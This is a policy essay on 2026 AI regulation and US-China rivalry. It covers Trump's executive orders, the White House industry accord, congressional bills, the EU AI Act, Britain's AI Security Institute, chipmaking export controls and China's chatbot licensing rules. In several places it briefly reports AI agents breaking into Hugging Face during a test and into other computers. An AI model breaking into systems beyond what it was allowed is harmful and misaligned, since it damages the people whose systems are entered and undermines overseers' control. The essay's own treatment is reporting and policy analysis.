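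Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, arguing that America was in a race with its adversaries and that fifty different sets of rules would slow it down. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order's two main measures. A Justice Department task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court can strike one down, or Congress can override it with a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

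On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that a patchwork of state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the policy. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's requests to Congress: protection for children, limits on electricity costs, respect for intellectual property, no censorship, and education in using AI. The list does not include runaway agents or biological weapons. If Congress had used the framework to replace the state laws, it might have removed duties about catastrophic risk without adding similar ones.

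The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has some merit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA. He points to online safety laws that require a service to check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it would need to do so, and a company can't easily obey both requirements. But the frontier AI laws of California and New York mostly ask the same few developers for the same kinds of document on different schedules. A developer could write one safety plan to the strictest standard and use the shortest deadline everywhere, which would be inconvenient but would hardly slow it enough to let China catch up.

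Not all state Republicans accept Trump's argument either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to a proposal in Congress to suspend state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

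### Ninety days becomes thirty

The clearest case of the China argument changing a safety rule came in May 2026. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find software flaws had alarmed banks and officials, and the White House prepared an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government their strongest models before release. Trump postponed the signing a few hours before it was due. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

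Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough in cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create any compulsory licence. It refers to "global AI dominance" and to theft by adversaries, but does not name China.

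The earlier draft reportedly set the review period at 14 to 90 days, so the maximum fell by two thirds. The argument seems to have shortened the review without eliminating it, but the link isn't certain because Trump didn't say which parts of the draft he disliked, and the draft is known only from press reports.

The framework that agencies wrote under the June order is secret. In September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. The signatories also told Trump that public debate would help America keep its lead over China. People on both sides now cite this lead to justify what they want, which suggests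 that it doesn't favour any one policy.

The administration considered going further. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order during the summer to set up a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, like the one for American stockbrokers, which writes rules for its members and can punish members who break them. The order had stalled by August.

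### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and prevent them from breaking into other systems
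- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure that someone fixes the faults

Trump called the accord morally binding, but no regulator can enforce it. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The companies have since promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report from December. The board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027.

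No government body chooses the auditors, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could hire a lenient auditor while its competitor hired a strict one. Unlike a common rule, the accord therefore doesn't yet assure each company that its competitors bear the same burden. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, but competitors that agree on how carefully to work risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

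The four promises don't mention China. Trump returned to the rivalry on 4 October, when he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told laboratories to disclose incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". No federal statute yet requires laboratories to disclose incidents.

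In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to go after foreign actors and criminals who misuse AI. It takes over from the department's earlier AI task force, which was meant to challenge state laws, so the same lawyers may end up both prosecuting misuse of AI and suing states that try to prevent it. Under its founding memo, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

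Trump signed the accord and asked six companies to adopt outside audits and board oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such measures would let China win the AI race. The remaining disagreement is over whether the law should require them.

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's statements have changed, though perhaps less than the headlines suggest. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In the same remarks, he accepted that some regulation was necessary, without saying what kind, and argued that winning the race would help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", as long as America didn't lose its edge over China.

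The next day Trump claimed that the industry was already regulated and that all America needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). That month he also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that China might be among those spreading the fear (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

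In early November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, CBS asked Trump whether America should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He thought the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, according to The Indian Express. He was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as the guardrails did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said that China had no guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the laws that its 2017 plan called for.

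Taken literally, the November condition is much looser than the one he set in May. He had refused to do anything that might get in the way of America's lead, but in November he objected only to falling far behind. A rule that took one month off a lead of four to seven months would not come close to causing that. But an answer in a television interview is weak evidence of policy, and he named no rule that he would sign. He also had a new reason to sound agreeable, because from January no bill can reach his desk without Democratic votes.

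### What the companies want

Several AI company leaders backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but by the end of the month their companies had signed an accord that leaves them to supervise themselves. The Associated Press notes that it isn't clear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

One charitable explanation is that no company wants to be bound alone. A chief executive can sincerely want a law that slows everyone while refusing to slow down without one, just as a government can want a treaty without disarming first. But the industry's lobbying fits this explanation less well. CCIA, whose members have included Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, though he signed it. In July, the sponsors of the leading federal bill advertised praise from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them. Trade groups speak for many members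 with different views, so this doesn't prove that any particular laboratory is insincere. A better test would be whether the six signatories support a bill that makes their own promises legally binding.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans as of *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

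By early December the old Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and the new one had yet to meet. Of the many bills proposed, the FRONTIER Act is probably the most worth following. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have suspended state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as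 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. The power over internal use is important because it would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face.

The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so states could still set stricter protections. Her new version would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and she may go ahead without him.

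Other proposals would do more. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to deal with the risks.

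Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house. Some Republicans want to slow AI down, and three members from both parties now chair an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests fitting bills to Trump's March framework. Trump would be more likely to sign such bills, but the framework mostly prioritizes issues other than those that worry voters who fear losing control of AI.

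Democrats are also divided. They haven't agreed on whether federal law should override state laws, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel that would take work away from their committees.

Tighter chip controls have met less resistance. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, and the scandal over Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese agent added momentum. The two parties agree more easily on restricting what China can buy than on restricting what American companies may build. This focus makes political sense, but it does little to address the accidents so far, all of which involved American models.

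### What the rules would cost

Safety rules can reduce a country's lead by taking time or money. Time is easier to compare with the lead, which most estimates put at four to seven months. The table shows the worst case for a review before release, in which the government uses the whole period and the company can do nothing useful while it waits.

| Length of review | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
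|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 75% | 43% |

Trump's objection in May therefore had some merit. Three months is a large part of a four-month lead, at least in theory. But a review that delays every American model by a month shortens the lead only once, because all the release dates move by the same amount. Research also continues during a review. Companies test their models for weeks anyway, and Chinese laboratories that learn from American releases have to wait too. The delay may not harm national security at all, since the government gets the model before anyone else does.

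Reports and audits take less time than a review because staff can do most of the work while training continues. An emergency order or a pause could cause a much longer delay. The argument about competition with China is strongest against a pause, since a year-long one that bound only American companies could use up their whole lead. Politicians who use the same argument against incident reports and pauses overlook how much the delays differ.

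The chief economist of CCIA, a technology industry group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers state AI laws in general, of which legislators passed 131 in 2025. Even if it is right, it is weak evidence about whether audits of half a dozen frontier developers would help China build a better model.

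Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That is plausible for laws that cover anyone who uses AI, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost all small businesses, because they can't afford training on that scale. Even if Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each spent $500 million a year on audits, reports and safety staff, which is probably an overestimate, the total of $2 billion would be about 0.3% of the $650 billion they planned to spend in 2026. The expense would be a larger share of spending for smaller laboratories such as Anthropic, but Anthropic has already promised to bear much of it. All six signatories committed to the accord's controls "regardless of whether this is required". If they meant it, a law requiring the same controls would add little to their costs and would mainly affect companies that planned to skip them.

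Experience so far weakly supports the same conclusion. California's law has applied to several of the leading laboratories since January 2026, and the American lead has not visibly collapsed. This year's estimates of it are close to Kahl's from November 2025. But the law's requirements are light, and too much else changed in the same year to isolate its effect. Astral Codex Ten's low estimate of what ordinary safety rules would cost is also based on reasoning rather than measurement.

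The more serious worry is that safety rules could slow development in ways that don't appear in a budget. The few people who can evaluate a frontier model are often the people who could improve it, and a vague rule may make lawyers cautious about things Congress never meant to forbid. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, has compared early AI rules to regulating the Wright brothers before their first flight, and legislators writing technical requirements in 2023 would certainly have got some of them wrong. That is a good argument for rules that Congress can revise, and for asking companies to report what they find before telling them how to build. The argument against regulating early has become less persuasive since AI agents began breaking into other people's computers.

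### What an accident would cost

Britain lost its lead in jet airliners through accidents. Its Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, the authorities grounded the rest, and a redesigned version entered service only in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's 707. Boeing went on to dominate the market. The Comet had passed the safety tests of its day because engineers didn't yet understand how the repeated stress of flight would weaken its cabin. Safety rules can therefore protect a country's lead only if they require people to look for the kinds of failure that could cause an accident.

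Even leaving out any victims, safety rules are worth having if they prevent more loss of the US lead over China than they cause. As a rough calculation, suppose a serious AI accident would make Congress halt frontier training for a year. Rules that were sure to delay training by one month would be worth it if they lowered the chance of that accident by more than about 8 percentage points. A three-month delay would require a reduction of more than 25 points, which is a lot to expect of any regulation, while a three-day delay would require less than one point. Incident reports and audits cause delays much closer to three days than to three months, so they could pass this test even if they prevented very little.

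The weak point is the assumption that an accident would bring a halt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to hearings, bills and an accord, but no binding federal rule in the five months that followed. Still, the public may be losing patience. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Congress already has the text of a ban before it, and after a worse accident, members in a hurry might vote for that instead of arguing about audits.

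## How Britain, the European Union and other allies balance safety and rivalry

The dispute in Washington over safety rules is largely about how much those rules would shrink the American lead. America's allies have no such lead to protect. According to ECFR's *Capability club*, a paper from a European foreign-policy think tank, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13. Allied governments want good models for their companies, hospitals and armies, but they have little say over how American or Chinese developers build them. The European Union has responded with binding rules and Britain with a laboratory that tests models. The Netherlands and Japan also matter because their companies make machines that China needs to produce chips.

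### Europe's rules for frontier models

The main European law is the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. Their developers must:

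- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay
- protect the models against theft

The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Even this lower threshold could miss an efficient Chinese model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the model underneath R1, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but this isn't automatic. It may have to do so more often if chip controls keep pushing Chinese developers to save compute.

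Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act covers suppliers outside the EU if they sell within it. Anthropic and Moonshot therefore have the same duties if their models meet the same test.

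The German regulator also notes that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. This exemption could matter a great deal, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A developer whose unreleased model did the same could argue that the Act didn't apply. The Commission could answer that developers must also address risks that arise from a model's development. The question will remain open until a court decides it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress, by contrast, would explicitly cover internal use.

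### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the Act in July 2026. The delay applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based on use. Duties for AI that helps choose job applicants or judge borrowers, for example, move from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, move from August 2027 to August 2028.

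The European Commission proposed the changes after companies and others told it during 2025 that the Act was hard to put into practice. The technical standards that were supposed to set out how companies could comply weren't ready. An argument about competitiveness also lay behind the proposal. In its account of the Act's aims, the Commission says wider use of AI could make Europe more innovative and competitive, and that legal uncertainty could slow that use.

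This is closer to Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading technology through the economy than to Amodei's about keeping a lead. The Omnibus left the duties on frontier models on schedule and added two prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. It is therefore weak evidence for the American claim that safety rules for frontier developers make a country lose the race. Europe relaxed the rules that affect many ordinary businesses and kept those that affect a handful of developers, few of them European. People whom a hiring system treats unfairly before December 2027 are among those harmed by the change.

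Keeping the frontier rules may still put Europe at a disadvantage. If an American company delays releasing a model in Europe while its lawyers check the rules, European banks and hospitals may have to wait for a tool that attackers elsewhere already have.

### Armies are outside the Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system. It also covers a system that is never sold in the EU, if European forces use only its output.

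The Act's explanation, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is mostly constitutional. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and deal with defence in a separate chapter. The recital also describes public international law as the better framework for military AI. EU governments had given Brussels little power over their armies, and they didn't use the AI Act to give it more.

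The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a defence ministry builds a targeting program on a general-purpose model that the public can also buy, the program is outside the Act, but the model's developer still has to test the model and report serious incidents. If the ministry's supplier then sells a version of the program to the police, that version comes under the Act.

Software that looks for terrorist suspects will be harder to classify, because an intelligence agency would call this national security, while a police force might call it ordinary law enforcement. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that the line between national and public security is hard to draw and that a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

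The EU's AI Act therefore does little about military escalation. A European army could put AI into its command systems at any pace without violating the Act.

### Britain tests but doesn't regulate

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff look for ways past a model's safeguards and tell the developer, who tries to fix the problem and reports back. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They also study what models can do. The institute's first general report found that AI was helping non-experts with laboratory work they previously could not do, according to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report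 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China, France and India all signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* explains that the institute's scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, and AI that undermines human control, but would not rule on free speech, bias or discrimination.

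Both decisions may have been made partly to please Trump, who had just taken office. But the institute kept its work on loss of control, the part that matters most for frontier safety.

Kyle also promised that testing would not be a "barrier to market access", and Britain still has no AI law that requires companies to give the institute access to their models or to act on its findings. Ministers prefer to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing bodies such as the privacy and competition regulators. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an August 2026 interview that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped working (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

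On 12 October Narayan announced changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. The changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the plans for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The duty to report might fall only on the hospitals and power companies that agents break into. In September Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes it as a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

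Events in 2026 showed the weakness of a voluntary system. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But the Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing such models. By 12 October the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

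The European Commission has a legal right to evaluate models, which the British institute lacks, but it has less experience of doing so. The US government could still tell an American company to refuse the Commission's evaluation. The company would then have to disobey its own government or risk its European sales. Britain currently has no means of forcing a company to make that choice.

### Britain between Washington and Beijing

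Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to cooperate with, compete with and challenge China, depending on the issue. British AI policy includes some of each. Britain invited China to Bletchley, and Kyle later told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and to share the results with allies. The institute can often examine Chinese models more easily than American ones, because many Chinese models have open weights that anyone can download.

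*Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), a speech by the technology secretary, makes the competitive case most clearly. She called proposals to pause AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, because other countries would exploit the technology instead. The American argument is similar, although Britain has far less of a lead to defend. She announced no measure aimed at China.

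Kendall's main concern was dependence. She said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Britain should make itself an "indispensable partner" by backing its own firms and working with other medium-sized countries. Britain's Sovereign AI fund will invest £500 million, about a thousandth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The fund might produce a useful chip designer, but it is very unlikely to produce a rival to OpenAI. Kendall added that none of this should weaken the relationship with the United States.

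### The machines that make the chips

American chip controls would be much less effective without the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other equipment that a modern chip plant needs. If these companies sold freely to China, the controls would cost American equipment makers business with little effect on China.

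The Dutch government has gradually given in to American demands for limits on chipmaking exports to China. In 2019, under heavy pressure, it stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China at the last minute. In 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced models of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, the older technology that Chinese plants use. The United States then restricted two more DUV models on its own authority, because they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of Dutch sovereignty.

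According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, the Netherlands put those two models of chipmaking machines under its own licensing system in September 2024, in terms copied from the American rules. The Dutch gained control over export licences by agreeing to follow much the same policy as Washington.

Japan put export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its officials said the rules weren't aimed at any particular country, and the text doesn't name China, although exports to China need individual licences. Japan had reason to be tactful, since Chinese plants are large customers and Japanese manufacturers rely on Chinese minerals. The United States rewarded Japan's cooperation in December 2024, when it extended its own rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

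The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, now threatens that arrangement. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they failed, the United States could impose its own rules on their machines. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". The ministry wants export decisions to remain national and prefers to judge licences case by case.

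Servicing is the most important part of the dispute. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in China, and two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would come late. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese plants would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%.

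Opponents expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They also expect Beijing to retaliate, perhaps by limiting raw material exports. China adopted decrees this year that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law.

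The servicing ban appeals to people who think AI will be decisive by 2028, because it would have its effect by then. The Dutch government also has to consider ASML's sales in the 2030s. It can fairly complain that American policy is inconsistent, because Washington lets Nvidia sell H200s to China and takes a quarter of the proceeds. A finished chip adds to China's compute as soon as it is installed, whereas a DUV machine needs a whole factory around it to produce any chips.

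### Moonshot looks for chips in Europe

In early November 2026 CNBC reported that Moonshot had been trying to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in European data centres. In the fullest account, Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), four anonymous sources described talks with "neoclouds", companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. The talks covered groups of 8,000 or more processors. One source said Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50% more up front than other customers because the operators feared a future ban. None of the sources said a deal had been closed.

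Two sources said that Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve its users. That is plausible because the company had temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 so that it could serve existing ones, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. But a third source knew of interest in training, and the same chips can do both. With 8-bit numbers, 8,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations, a frontier-sized training run by the standard of Biden's order, in about a month at full speed or about three months at a more realistic third of full speed.

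When the talks took place, neither European nor American law clearly forbade the rental. The American rule that followed two weeks later sets a limit of about 330 such chips, and Moonshot had wanted about 24 times that many. A European operator that wants to exceed the limit has to satisfy officials in Washington about a customer it serves in Europe, under a rule that no European parliament voted on. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act would apply to this rule almost word for word.

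European governments could reasonably disagree with Washington about the aim as well. The AI Act regulates models according to what they can do and how their developers manage the risks. If Moonshot served European customers from a data centre in Europe and followed the Act, the Commission would be supervising a Chinese developer that had European business to lose. American officials want Moonshot to have less compute, however carefully it behaves. Both aims are defensible, but they conflict when a European data centre has to decide whether to supply Moonshot with compute on a large scale.

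### What allies gain and risk by following Washington

Allies that cooperate get access to the best models, some early warning of what those models can do, and American chips for their own data centres. Britain's institute could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos within weeks, and no Chinese developer has offered it anything comparable. A government that believes the argument for a democratic lead also expects that lead to make the world safer, with others bearing the expense.

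The main risk is that allies can suddenly lose access to American models, so they can't plan hospital systems or air defence networks around them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, says that the administration acted for domestic reasons and gave no serious thought to the effect on allies, who lost the model as "mere collateral damage". In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords exchange that month, a peer complains that Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

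Washington could also use its allies' dependence on American technology as leverage. According to the ECFR paper, Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. If it demanded weaker safety rules in exchange for access to models, European governments would have to choose between those rules and the security that the models provide.

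### The middle powers' alternative

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, should work together to avoid coercion. The clearest result in AI so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It asks companies for pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission.

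The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text is not binding. Britain's absence is odd, given how much its institute could contribute. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead work on a global agreement, and that Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

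The call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that a group such as the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil let companies sell in their combined markets only if they pass agreed tests and independent audits. This is the most practical middle-power proposal, because the EU already has part of the regulatory system it would need and a company is less likely to abandon several large markets than one. It would still fail if Washington retaliated with tariffs or cut off access to models, unless the members stayed together.

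Others want middle powers to be able to leave their suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc could threaten to move to open-weight models if the United States restricted access. The threat has some force because nobody can switch off a model a country has already downloaded. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and running them well usually takes Nvidia chips.

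The most ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build their own frontier model. Leicht still thinks that access deals and mutual dependence are their best hope. But he argues that if frontier models prove decisive and America stays unreliable, a country that wants real sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". The ECFR paper proposes that a club of countries share the cost and also try other technical approaches. Gideon Rachman is gloomier in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse.

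A shared frontier project would also be hard to reconcile with the call for control. In the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually raises the risk of disaster, and a team that starts far behind is the most tempted to skip precautions. Middle powers could reduce that danger by holding their own project to the tests they want to impose on others, but the project would then take longer to catch up.

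## How China regulates its private AI firms

China regulates its AI developers, although American politicians who oppose safety rules often assume that it doesn't. In September 2026 Trump told Fox News that China "doesn't have guardrails", that "President Xi is the guardrail", and that "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. A start-up that wants to open a chatbot in Beijing has to test the model's answers, give the results to the internet regulator and, in practice, wait for permission. But most of China's rules exist to keep the party in control of information, technology and companies, and far fewer deal with the accidents and misuse that make people worry about frontier models.

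### Before a chatbot opens to the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and chief online censor, writes most of the civil rules for AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the software that selects what appears in a news feed or an online shop. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The operator describes what the algorithm does and submits its own assessment of the risks. It must also let users turn off personalised recommendations.

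In August 2023 the CAC and six other agencies extended this system to chatbots and image generators, through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A company that offers such a service to the public in China must:

- train its models on lawfully obtained data, with consent where the data is personal
- keep out prohibited content, which ranges from discrimination to anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system
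- stop illegal output when it finds some, retrain the model to prevent more, and tell the authorities
- explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask
- carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, if the service could sway public opinion

Officials apply the last duty to practically every public chatbot, even though its condition sounds selective. Companies normally wait for the CAC's approval before they launch, although the measures refer to this step as filing.

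A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts a random 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to at least 90%. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of the ones it gets. It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

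Most of the 31 risks listed in the document concern content a model might produce, such as statements that harm the national image or insult an ethnic group. The document also asks providers to consider longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these.

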